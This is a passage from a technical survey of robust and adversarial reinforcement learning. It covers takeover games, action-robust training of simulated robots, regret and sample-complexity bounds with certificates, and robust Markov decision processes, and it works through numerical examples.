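The first two cases correct the claim in their 2022 paper that both players must always randomise. In the third case, each player moves with the probability that makes the other indifferent between moving and doing nothing, as with the two doors in the matrix game. If a = 2, d = 3 and Δ = 10, the agent defends 80% of the time and the adversary attacks 30% of the time. The adversary gains control only if it attacks while the agent does nothing, which happens on 6% of steps.

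In general, the probability of a takeover is ad/Δ², and the agent has the same probability of winning control back. The game therefore determines both κ and δ, which the designer previously had to supply. When this probability is 6%, each player keeps control for about 17 steps on average. If the stakes double to Δ = 20, the probability falls to 1.5%, because the agent guards more often and the adversary responds by attacking less. In contrast, an adversary with a prepaid takeover uses it where the stakes are highest.

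Raising the attack cost a can make takeovers more frequent and still leave the agent better off. If a rises from 2 to 4 and Δ stays at 10, the adversary still attacks 30% of the time, but the agent defends only 60% of the time, so takeovers become twice as frequent. The contest adds d − ad/Δ to the agent's expected cost, and this falls from 2.4 to 1.8 per step. Judging a defence only by the number of takeovers would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

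These solutions assume that both players know the costs and who has control, which removes the secrecy of FlipIt. They also require a model of the system, so the players compute their policies instead of learning them. For a system with one continuous variable and quadratic costs, Banik and Bopardikar derive probabilities that are the same in every state, because Δ, a and d all grow in proportion. With more variables, they can give only approximate policies and bounds on the values. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, 2024) extends the game to networks, where the players move control from one connected system to another.

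### Takeovers that are not attacks

An agent that treats takeovers as harmful has a reason to avoid states where takeovers are more likely, so designers should not model authorised intervention as an attack. The mathematics of takeover games also works for partners. *Flip Co-op* (2025) applies it to a human and an autonomous system that share control, and in *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) give both partners the same total cost to minimise.

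In their model, the human can try to take over from the machine at a cost of h, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Let Δ now be how much future costs fall if the human has control. Trying is worthwhile when pΔ is at least h. The machine can guarantee the handover by requesting it at a cost of a. During an attempt, the request is worthwhile if (1−p)Δ exceeds a. With p = 0.8, h = 2 and a = 1, the human should try to take over once Δ reaches 2.5, and the machine should request the handover during an attempt once Δ exceeds 5. The machine has no reason to avoid states where the human may try to take over, because under the best joint policy the human does so only when it lowers their shared expected cost.

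## Simulated robots whose actions are replaced or pushed

An agent on a grid applies the κ-rule by searching one row of its table for the best and worst actions. A robot's motors accept any setting within a range, so its actions can't all be listed in a row. Researchers who study takeovers of robots therefore train neural networks to find the helpful and harmful actions. Most test the results in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-dimensional running robot called the half-cheetah.

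### A second learner that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used Morimoto and Doya's idea that an unknown force can represent errors in a simulator. Extra friction, for instance, acts like a force opposing motion. They trained one neural network, the agent, to move the robot's joints and another, the adversary, to apply forces at points chosen by the designers, such as the hopper's foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The two take turns learning, with one policy fixed while the other improves.

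The adversary learned to push in ways that made the task harder. When a cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and risked running out of bounds.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. The policies trained with an adversary had higher average scores on the walker, hopper, half-cheetah and a swimming robot, even when nothing disturbed the robots. The best single policies had closer scores. With an adversary, the best walker policy scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 without one, and the best half-cheetah policy scored 5,444, compared with 5,093. The best hopper and swimmer policies did very slightly worse with an adversary. Part of the average gain may therefore have come from fewer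 failed training runs. Training with an adversary also gave better results when the researchers changed the robots' mass or friction, and when they trained a new adversary against each finished policy.

The designer has to set the maximum force. A higher maximum focuses training on worse cases, but Pinto and colleagues warn that too much force makes learning unstable and can prevent the agent from ever succeeding. *UACER* (2025), a successor, still caps the force separately for each task to keep the policy from collapsing.

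### Replacing an action or blending two

Pinto and colleagues considered giving the adversary the agent's own controls, like a driving instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car, but thought that separate forces offered more. Tessler and colleagues chose the shared controls, which limit the adversary to things the robot could do to itself. They studied two ways of sharing them:

- **Replaced action:** the robot carries out the agent's action a with probability 1−κ and the adversary's action b with probability κ.
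- **Blended action:** the robot always carries out (1−κ)a + κb.

In the blended model, κ is a share of the control signal, not a probability. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove and blending to a constant force, such as the drag of extra weight. In both models, the designer supplies only κ and does not have to list the masses or frictions the robot might meet. However, the policy is robust only to disturbances that resemble a wrong action. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) makes this objection, noting that such models suit uncertain actions better than lasting disturbances to the robot's dynamics.

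With replaced actions, the value equation splits into two separate parts:

V(s) = (1−κ) maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)] + κ min_b E[r + γV(s′)]

This is the κ-operator again. A single action is optimal for the first term whatever the adversary does, so the agent never needs to randomise.

Blending removes the split, because the value of the agent's action a now depends on the adversary's action b. Tessler and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state problem in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action, so −1 and 1 earn the most. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is (1−2κ)², or 0.64 at κ = 0.1. When κ is at least 0.5, the adversary can reduce the reward of any fixed action to zero.

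Now let the agent play 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected reward is

½[(1−κ) + κb]² + ½[−(1−κ) + κb]² = (1−κ)² + κ²b²

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, which leaves the agent with (1−κ)², or 0.81 at κ = 0.1, because any push that hurts one of the agent's two actions helps the other by more. (The paper's appendix prints the last term as κ²b, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) The order of play also matters if neither side randomises. The agent can then guarantee 0.81 if it sees b before acting, but only 0.64 if it moves first.

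In the replaced-action version of the same problem, the agent plays 1, the adversary plays 0, and the expected reward is 1−κ, or 0.9. The adversary gains nothing from knowing the agent's action.

### Solving the game by policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating policies and improving them. For replaced actions, each round of Tessler and colleagues' version has three steps:

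1. Treat the adversary's current policy as part of the environment and compute the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. Take the value V of the two policies together, and find the action in each state that minimises E[r + γV(s′)].
3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards those actions, so that it picks them with probability η and otherwise acts as before.

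They prove that each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. At η = 1, the adversary switches completely in every round and the factor is γ, as for the κ-rule. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and reducing the error to a tenth takes up to 230 rounds, compared with 22 at η = 1.

Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate errors better, though they did not analyse this. One difficulty they note is that a small change in the adversary's policy can cause a large change in the agent's. This happens with Ledge and Plain if κ = 0.05, η = 0.1, and the adversary starts out always picking the better action. If the adversary picks the worse action with probability q, Ledge is worth 10 − 5.5q and Plain 8 − 0.2q. After four rounds q is 0.34 and the agent still goes to Ledge, but after the fifth q is 0.41 and the agent goes to Plain.

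The values also approach the solution from above, because in every round the agent responds optimally to an adversary whose policy is not yet the most harmful one. If a designer stops early, the computed value overstates what the policy guarantees. In the example, the computed value at Ledge is more than 8 points in the first four rounds, but the true value against a fully hostile adversary is 4.5.

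The second step is harder for blended actions because the harm from b depends on a. The adversary therefore cannot simply look for the most harmful b, and each state requires solving a small simultaneous game.

### From exact steps to neural networks

The robot version builds on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains a critic network to estimate Q(s,a) and an actor network to output one action for each state. The critic's slope shows which small change to the action would raise its value, and the actor shifts in that direction. Tessler and colleagues add an adversary network that shifts in the opposite direction. If a′ and b′ are the outputs of the two networks in the next state, the critic's target is:

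Replaced: r + γ[ (1−κ)Q(s′,a′) + κQ(s′,b′) ]

Blended: r + γQ(s′, (1−κ)a′ + κb′)

The first line is the target of Q(κ), with the actor's output replacing the maximum and the adversary's output replacing the minimum. The adversary actually acts during training, and the program stores the action the robot carried out, so the critic does not count the loss from a takeover twice.

Theory partly supports gradient training. For replaced actions, Tessler and colleagues prove that a standard gradient method would move towards the adversary's most harmful one-step reply. But the convergence proof assumes a finite set of states, exact values and an agent that finds its best reply in every round. In practice, networks approximate the values, and the actor takes only a few gradient steps. The blended version has less theoretical support. Its networks output a single action, so they cannot represent the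 random policy that the agent may need, and the link between the harmful reply and the gradient does not hold. Tessler and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic.

### Tests with changed masses and random actions

They tuned the method on the hopper, trying κ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, between 2 and 20 actor updates per adversary update, and three ways of exploring. For each configuration they trained with five random seeds and ran the final policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary, on hoppers with masses not used in training.

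With replaced actions, the hopper did best at κ between 0.1 and 0.15. With blended actions, there was no clear pattern, and small changes to the settings could change the results radically. The researchers chose κ = 0.1 for both, with ten actor updates per adversary update for replacement and one for blending.

They then used the same settings on other robots. In one set of tests they varied the robot's mass, and in another they replaced some of its actions with random ones. Both versions scored higher than ordinary DDPG on most robots. The replacement version did better than the other on the hopper, but not on every robot.

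The inverted pendulum was an exception, because the replaced-action policy did worse there than the ordinary one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on the hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for a task in which the agent has to keep a pole balanced. At κ = 0.1, a full episode of 1,000 steps contains about 100 hostile actions, and the episode ends early if the pole falls.

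These tests are weak evidence of how the policies would handle real attacks, since neither a changed mass nor a random action is aimed at a policy's weak points. Random failures did far less harm than hostile ones at Ledge and in the car-racing experiment. Training a new adversary against each finished policy, as Pinto and colleagues did, would have been more informative.

Other researchers have since used both models. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) includes blending as a baseline for drones and adds noise to the training loss to get a random policy. In *Neetyabhas*, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) extend the method to lockdown and vaccination policy in a simulated community of 1,000 people.

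### Why robots improved even without disturbances

On most robots, the policies also beat DDPG without disturbances. This is surprising because a cautious policy should give up some reward when there is no attack, as the agent does when it chooses Plain.

One possible reason is exploration, since the adversary forces the robot into situations it would not otherwise enter and the agent learns from them. On the hopper, replaced-action training beat the baseline even without added exploration noise. Another is that the robust target itself acts as regularisation, steering the network away from solutions that work only under the exact training conditions.

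Tessler and colleagues separated the effect of the robust targets from that of the adversary's presence by keeping the targets but letting the agent act alone during training. With blended actions, most of the gain remained, so it came mainly from the targets. With replaced actions, the gain depended on both.

The second result appears to conflict with Q(κ), which learns its defence without experiencing any takeovers. This may be because the agents in the grid experiments had tried the harmful actions themselves, whereas a DDPG agent explores close to its own preferred action. If the adversary never acts, the critic has to extrapolate the value of b′ from quite different actions, and its estimate may be poor. A blended action at κ = 0.1 stays near the agent's own, where the critic has plenty of data.

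### When a better-trained adversary makes the agent worse

Tessler and colleagues tested whether it matters which network gets more training by reversing the ratio, so that the adversary received several updates for each update of the actor, and the agent's performance fell. In theory, the ratio should not matter for replaced actions, because the game has the same value whichever side moves first, and the convergence proof still holds if the adversary computes its best reply and the agent takes the small step.

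The paper offers two explanations. Total training time was the same, so the actor received fewer updates. The stronger adversary may also have driven the pair to a poor solution before the actor had learned much. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Neither contradicts the theorem, which applies only to exact solutions and not to partly trained networks.

A similar problem occurs in Pinto and colleagues' setting. According to *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary there can converge faster than the agent and produce overly aggressive disturbances. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains an agent against a group of adversaries and normally updates only the few that do the most damage. When the researchers updated the whole group instead, the agent did badly even against the most damaging of the adversaries it had trained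 against.

A common remedy is to start with a weak adversary and strengthen it during training, as Pan and colleagues did with their racing driver. *LiRA* (2024) automates this schedule. In a test on a real walking robot, with 160 episodes over about 80 minutes, the method kept the disturbance at the normal noise level for the first half of training and then strengthened it. The robot learned to respond to large disturbances by reducing its stiffness and walking in the direction of the push.

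### Calculating the worst push instead of training an adversary

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, by Nie, Fu and colleagues, uses no adversary network, which avoids the race between two learners. The attacker may add a disturbance to every action, with each component between −ε and ε. Actions range from −1 to 1, and ε was 0.15 for a four-legged robot called Ant and 0.2 for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. This attack resembles blending, which can shift an action by up to 0.2 when κ = 0.1.

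A second critic learns the value of the agent's policy under the worst such disturbance:

Q_adv(s,a) ← r + γ min_d Q_adv(s′, a′ + d)

To find the minimum, the program starts from some d and takes 15 to 20 small steps in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. The agent trains without attacks, as in Q(κ). Its policy maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary critic and the worst-case critic, with 40% to 60% of the weight on each. In the version for deterministic policies, the gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict, and the algorithm then removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other.

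Nie and colleagues prove that the worst-case values converge for any fixed policy and that each exact improvement step leaves the policy at least as good against its worst attacker. Their proof that the policy becomes optimal swaps a maximum over actions with a minimum over disturbances, which is not always valid for fixed actions. In the squared-reward problem at ε = 0.2, the value is 0.64 if the agent commits first and 1 if the attacker does. A deterministic version can therefore do no better than the best deterministic policy, which may guarantee less than a randomized one.

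The researchers added the method to two standard algorithms, TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and PPO, which learns a stochastic one. They trained each method with at least ten seeds and tested it under five conditions, ranging from no disturbance to a strongest attack. For the strongest attack, they trained a separate worst-case critic against each finished policy. The table gives TD3's average returns without an attack and under the strongest one.

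| Method | Ant | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 trained with random noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Tessler and colleagues, better of the two models | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| TD3 with worst-case critic | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

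The new method had the highest average in every column, but under the strongest attack it led by only 102 points on the walker and 287 on the half-cheetah. Both leads are smaller than every method's standard error on that robot. Even the new method's policies lost between half and three quarters of their return. Its advantage was clearer under a weaker attack that used the ordinary critic, which does not account for later disturbances. Under that attack, it scored 4,006 on the walker, compared with 3,189 for training with random noise and 1,938 for plain TD3. The strongest attack did much less damage when ε was halved, and the new method then scored 4,099 on the walker, compared with 2,492 for TD3.

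Without any disturbance, Tessler and colleagues' method scored far below TD3 in the table, which seems to contradict the finding that robust training does not lower performance when no attack comes. Nie and colleagues ran the method with its original settings, which came from the hopper. It reached 91% of TD3's undisturbed score on the hopper, 66% on the walker, and 15% or less on Ant and the half-cheetah. Poorly transferred settings could explain much of this pattern. The attacks also match the disturbances that the new method trains for, a small push at every step, and none of the tests included occasional replacement of whole actions.

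Under the strongest attack, PPO with the worst-case critic still scored 2,575 points on the hopper and 1,936 on the walker, far more than the TD3 version. A random policy like PPO's should have an advantage when both sides act at once. However, plain PPO also held up better than plain TD3 on these two robots, and the algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of randomness.

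In a small maze, TD3 learned a path close to the walls, while the path learned with the worst-case critic stayed farther away, much as Q(κ)'s did around the puddles. On the walker, training with the worst-case critic took 5.4 hours, compared with 1.9 for the same number of steps with TD3, because it repeatedly searched for the worst disturbance. However, it learned more from each step and matched TD3's final score after 2.7 hours.

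### Letting the strength of the attack depend on the state

Nie and colleagues name the fixed limit ε as a weakness of their model. Any single limit will be too weak in some places and too strong in others, such as on a narrow bridge. Schott and colleagues instead limit the damage. Let f be a share between 0 and 1. An attack is permissible only if an agent that adapts to it as well as possible can still achieve:

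Q_attacked(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + f [ Q_normal(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a) ]

Q_normal is the best value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best value under the strongest attack. If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 20 and f = 0.6, the attack must still allow a value of at least 68.

The right-hand side equals f times the normal value plus 1−f times the worst value, which has the same form as the κ-rule with κ = 1−f. If the attacker uses its full allowance, an agent at Start should prefer Plain whenever f is below 0.981, the same threshold as κ = 0.019. In longer problems the two rules differ. The κ-rule describes a possible environment with random takeovers, but Schott and colleagues show that in general no environment has exactly these averaged values. They therefore use the average only as a limit on the attacker.

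Finding the permissible strength exactly would require solving a new planning problem for every possible attack, so the practical version estimates it. A critic network learns to predict the return after an attack of a given strength, using a slightly older copy of the agent in place of the ideally adapted one. At each step the program checks 40 strengths and finds the strongest that the limit allows. It then draws the actual strength at random, so that only 1% of draws exceed that strength and half fall below 15% of it. Training therefore consists mostly of mild attacks, with an occasional severe one.

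Schott and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, with three seeds per setting. They started from an agent with 20 million steps of ordinary training and trained it for 30 million more under attack. Values of f between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection, but in the main test the agent with f = 0.6 scored higher both with and without attacks. With other types of attack, some baselines slightly outperformed it at particular strengths.

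All these attacks falsified the robot's sensor readings. The definition also covers attacks on the robot's movements, and the paper includes an algorithm for them, but Schott and colleagues left experiments on such attacks to future work.

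## How much experience a robust policy takes: learning with certificates

The convergence proofs for the κ-rule show that the values eventually become correct, but not how long that takes. Schott and colleagues trained their half-cheetah for 50 million steps with no way to tell how close the result was to the best possible policy. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an algorithm called ARRLC (Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates) for problems small enough to fit in a table. The adversary replaces the agent's action with probability κ, as in the first of Tessler and colleagues' two models. After every episode, ARRLC calculates how far its current policy can be from the best robust one. Liu, Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of episodes it needs.

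### Working backwards from the last step

The problem has S states and A actions, and every episode lasts H steps. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, so the return of an episode lies between 0 and H. Rewards and transition probabilities may change from one step to the next, so each state has a separate value V_h(s) for every step h. Nothing follows the last step, which gives the calculation a starting point:

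V_{H+1}(s) = 0

Q_h(s,a) = R_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

V_h(s) = (1−κ) maxₐ Q_h(s,a) + κ minₐ Q_h(s,a)

This is the κ-operator without a discount factor. A designer who knew the rewards and transition probabilities could fill in the table in one pass from h = H to h = 1. To find what a given policy guarantees, the designer would replace the maximum with the average over that policy's actions.

Liu and colleagues prove by induction over the steps that some deterministic policy is optimal. Tessler and colleagues had already shown this by treating the problem as a two-player game.

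Any return a policy guarantees at a takeover probability of κ = 0.2 also holds at every lower probability, because the stronger adversary can imitate a weaker one. For example, it can imitate an adversary with κ = 0.1 by picking the agent's own action in half of its takeovers.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

A learner has to estimate the rewards and transitions. ARRLC averages the rewards it has received for each action and counts how often the action led to each next state. It then runs the backward calculation on these estimates twice, once adding a margin of error θ to every entry and once subtracting it:

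Q⁺(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated average of V⁺(s′) + θ

Q⁻(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated average of V⁻(s′) − θ

The margin shrinks as the learner tries the action more often and is wider where the value of the next state varies more. The algorithm keeps both estimates between zero and the most reward the agent could still collect. With high probability, the true values lie between the two estimates.

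The agent takes the action with the highest Q⁺, called a⁺ here, and the simulated adversary takes the action with the lowest Q⁻, called a⁻. Both estimates of the state's value use this pair of actions:

V⁺(s) = (1−κ) Q⁺(s,a⁺) + κ Q⁺(s,a⁻)

V⁻(s) = (1−κ) Q⁻(s,a⁺) + κ Q⁻(s,a⁻)

Suppose the learner has these estimates for a state at the last step:

| | Estimated reward | Margin θ | Q⁻ | Q⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
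| Action 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Action 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Action 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The agent takes action 1 and the adversary takes action 3. At κ = 0.2, V⁺ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and V⁻ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Action 2 could still be the best action or the worst, because its range overlaps both of the others. Neither side tries it for now, because action 1 has a higher Q⁺ and action 3 has a lower Q⁻. If the margin for action 2 were 0.45, its estimates would be 0.05 and 0.95, and both sides would try it.

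The simulated adversary also relies on estimates, so it may pick the wrong action, but the bounds still hold. The lowest Q⁻ in a state cannot exceed the Q⁻ of the truly worst action, which cannot exceed that action's true value. V⁻ therefore never exceeds the value that the agent's policy guarantees. V⁺ is never lower than the best robust value, because the agent's action has the highest Q⁺ and no action is worth less than the true minimum.

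### What a certificate guarantees

At the start of an episode, the best robust value and the value of the current policy both lie between V⁻ and V⁺. The policy can therefore fall short of the best one by at most V⁺ − V⁻, and this gap is the certificate. When training ends, ARRLC returns the policy that had the smallest gap.

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea so that people could know how good a policy is before it runs. The usual guarantees limit either the regret, which is the total reward lost over all episodes because the policies were not yet optimal, or the number of bad episodes, but neither kind identifies which episodes are bad. With a certificate for each episode, a doctor could step in whenever the guaranteed result of a treatment policy was too low. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends certificates as a test before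 deployment, so that a policy goes into use only once its gap is small enough.

A certificate concerns the average return, so a single episode can still turn out much worse. ARRLC's certificates don't apply if the real machine behaves differently from the simulator, if takeovers are more frequent than the designer's κ, or if they tend to last for several steps.

### How many episodes it takes

Over K episodes, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability the total regret is at most about

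√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof adds up the certificates of all K episodes, and this sum is at least as large as the regret. Because the smallest certificate cannot exceed the average one, dividing the bound by K also limits the error of the returned policy. To bring that error below ε, the learner needs at most about

SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes. The first term is the one that papers usually quote. It quadruples when the designer halves the permitted error.

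In a problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, an ε of 0.5 is 5% of the highest possible return. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is then 80,000/0.25 = 320,000 episodes, and the second is 1,600,000/0.5 = 3.2 million, ten times as many. The paper states that the first term dominates once ε is at most H/S, which is 0.5 here. By its own formula, however, ε must be at most 1/S, or 0.05, and at that value both terms are 32 million episodes.

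These figures show how the requirement grows, but they don't predict training time. With a 5% chance of failure, the squared logarithm would multiply 320,000 by more than 500. The margin θ also contains a term of about 826/N, where N is the number of visits, multiplied by a separate logarithmic factor of about 23. If 320,000 episodes were spread evenly over the table, each entry would have 4,000 visits, and this term would still add nearly 5 points to the margin at every step. The certificate would be useless, because the return is always between 0 and 10. In practice the learner concentrates on the actions that matter, so it can do much better than the bound.

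### What general game solvers need

Takeovers form a zero-sum game, so a designer could also use a general algorithm for such games. The Nash-VI algorithm from *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) needs about SABH³/ε² episodes, where B is the number of the opponent's actions. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the factor AB with the larger of A and B, but its bound grows with H⁵ instead of H³.

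| Method | Episodes (first term only) | In the example, with B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARRLC | SAH³/ε² | 320,000 |
| Nash-VI | SABH³/ε² | 1.28 million |
| V-learning | SAH⁵/ε² | 32 million |

In a general game both actions affect the environment, so each of the 16 action pairs in the example could have its own result, and Nash-VI has to estimate them all. When the adversary replaces the agent's action, only one action reaches the environment, so each state has four results to learn. Both sides also choose from the same actions, so what the learner finds out while simulating the adversary is equally useful for the agent.

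The agent also never needs to randomise. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) finds a similar advantage when a learner has only a fixed set of records. In turn-based games, where deterministic policies are enough, the paper's bound does not have the extra factor of AB.

V-learning also avoids the pairs, by storing only one value per state, and it doesn't need to see the opponent's actions. But it returns a nested mixture of many policies, which is awkward to store and run, while ARRLC returns a single deterministic policy.

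Liu and colleagues also give a version of their method that, like Q-learning, keeps no record of transitions and updates only the entries it visits. Its estimates are less stable, so it changes the action in a state only when the new one has a better lower bound. This version needs about SAH⁵/ε² episodes, the same as V-learning, so the saving over both game solvers depends on learning a model of the environment as well as on the structure of takeovers.

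### Is the bound the best possible?

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that, without an adversary, every algorithm needs at least about SAH³/ε² episodes on some problem. They construct a family of problems in which the agent chooses how long to wait, then moves through a tree of states to one of many end points. From there it reaches, with equal probability, either a state that gives 1 point per step or one that gives nothing. Only one action, taken at a particular end point and step, slightly improves these odds.

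The learner must find this action among about HSA combinations of step, state and action. The good state is worth about H points, so an error below ε requires detecting a difference of about ε/H in the probability of reaching it. This takes about H²/ε² tries for each combination, or SAH³/ε² in total. The same problems show that the regret must be at least about √(SAH³K). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states this bound as √(H²SAT), where T = HK is the number of steps.

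When κ = 0, the takeover problem is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so Liu and colleagues conclude that these lower bounds also apply to the takeover problem and that ARRLC is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In the published version, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add that robustness comes "without additional complexity costs".

The argument shows how the requirement depends on S, A, H and K for an algorithm that has to work for every κ, but not how it depends on κ. At κ = 1 the agent never acts, so all policies are equally good and the regret is zero from the first episode. ARRLC's certificate still starts at H and shrinks only as the learner finds out what the adversary can do. The proof bounds regret by the sum of these certificates, so its bound cannot fall to zero.

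The hard problems become easier when takeovers occur. At κ = 0.2, an agent that has to wait 20 steps has only about a 1% chance of keeping control throughout, so knowing the right moment gains it very little. The problems become hard again with a small change: chance decides when the agent leaves and where it ends up, so the agent needs control only at the decisive step. The right action then adds 1−κ times as much value as before, and a rough calculation gives a minimum of about (1−κ)²SAH³/ε² episodes. At κ = 0.2 that is 64% of the ordinary figure, so the claim of optimality holds there up to a constant factor. As κ approaches 1, the minimum from this calculation goes to zero, while ARRLC's bound does not change.

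### Tests on a cliff and a pendulum

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on cliff walking on a 4-by-12 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. They set κ to 0.2 and the episode length to 100 steps. After training, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or with a fixed hostile one (a step towards the cliff or a 0.5-newton push to the left). They averaged the results over 100 runs.

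ARRLC builds on ORLC, an algorithm by Dann and colleagues that doesn't account for takeovers. Under these disturbances, ARRLC earned much more reward than ORLC. It also converged in fewer episodes than the κ-operator method of Klima and colleagues. The paper presents both results as curves, with few numbers in the text.

The second comparison doesn't show which part of ARRLC made it faster. ARRLC recalculates its entire table after every episode and favors actions it has little data on, while Klima and colleagues' method corrects one entry per step. A test of the version without a model of transitions would have helped separate these effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

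The hostile actions were also weaker than the ones ARRLC is designed to handle. A step towards the cliff is the obvious attack on an agent next to the edge, but always pushing the cart to the left is predictable. A worst-case adversary would push it whichever way the pole was already falling. The pendulum's positions and speeds are also continuous, so the theorem for finite tables doesn't cover it directly.

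### Carrying out harmful actions or only calculating them

During training, ARRLC carries out the simulated adversary's action with probability κ. Q(κ) only calculates what a takeover would do, and it learns the results of harmful actions from the agent's random exploration. ARRLC's agent doesn't explore randomly but always takes the action with the highest Q⁺, so in the example above it would never try action 3. The certificate depends on data about that action, which the simulated takeovers provide. They also lead the learner into states that the agent would avoid but a real adversary could force it into.

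A low κ makes these takeovers rare, but it also makes them less important. At κ = 0.001, only about one ten-step episode in a hundred contains a takeover, and an error of 1 point in the entry for the adversary's action changes the state's value by 0.001.

This kind of training is acceptable only in a simulator, as Liu and colleagues intend, because on real equipment it would be deliberate sabotage.

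For robots, the amount of computation needed to find the adversary's actions also matters. Kim and a co-author presented EAR-DDPG (Efficient Action Robust DDPG) in 2026, a method for blended actions that doesn't train an adversary network. The most harmful action lies approximately at a corner of the permitted range, where every motor is at one of its limits, so the program can evaluate all the corners in parallel. A robot with six motors has 64 corners, but each additional motor doubles the number. EAR-DDPG shortens training but, unlike ARRLC, doesn't guarantee a limit on the number of episodes.

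ARRLC's guarantee also doesn't extend to neural networks, because its margins depend on how often the learner has visited each entry, and a robot may never be in exactly the same state twice. The closest result for large problems is in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), where the adversary changes the transitions instead of the actions. It bounds the regret in terms of the robust Bellman-eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many different situations the learner has to see before its estimates become reliable elsewhere. Changed transitions may also lead to states that never occur in training, whereas in a takeover the adversary can only do things that the learner can try for itself. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) analyses this difficulty.

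## An adversary who chooses the next state itself

In a takeover, the adversary can carry out only actions available to the agent, but other disturbances are not limited in this way. A gust of wind can push a drone to a place where none of its controls would have taken it, and a faulty simulator can predict the wrong next state for a harmless action. Robust Markov decision processes cover these cases. The agent keeps control of its actions, but an adversary, called nature in this literature, chooses the transition. The standard theory comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) builds a learning algorithm on this theory.

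### The uncertainty set and the value equation

An ordinary Markov decision process has one probability distribution over successor states for each state and action. A robust one has a whole set of them, the uncertainty set P(s,a). The designer normally builds this set around a nominal model, such as a simulator, and makes it larger the less the model can be trusted. At each step the agent picks an action, and nature picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent:

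V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′) ], with the minimum over all p in P(s,a)

If each set contains only the nominal distribution, this is the ordinary value equation. If each set contains every distribution over the possible successors, the minimizing distribution puts all its probability on the worst one, which gives Heger's rule. A designer can choose any set in between.

The values converge, as they do for the κ-operator, because taking the lowest of several averages is also a non-expansion. Nilim and El Ghaoui also proved that the agent and nature can commit to their policies in either order without changing the value, so the problem is a zero-sum game. Once the agent has chosen a policy, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the distributions in the set. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) calls this process an "adversarial MDP".

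Ignoring errors in the model can lead to a poor policy. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) constructs a problem with three states and two actions in which the best policy for the nominal model does worse than random choice when an adversary can slightly alter the transitions.

### Why the set should be rectangular

The value equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is correct only if the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices at any other. A set of allowed choices with this property is called rectangular.

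Suppose an agent has to cross two bridges. Bad weather can make it fall with a probability of up to 0.2 on each, but the two probabilities can sum to at most 0.2. In the worst case, the full 0.2 falls on one bridge, and the agent crosses both with probability 0.8. The value equation uses 0.2 for each bridge and gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An agent that relied on this figure would take a detour with a success rate of 0.7 instead of the bridges.

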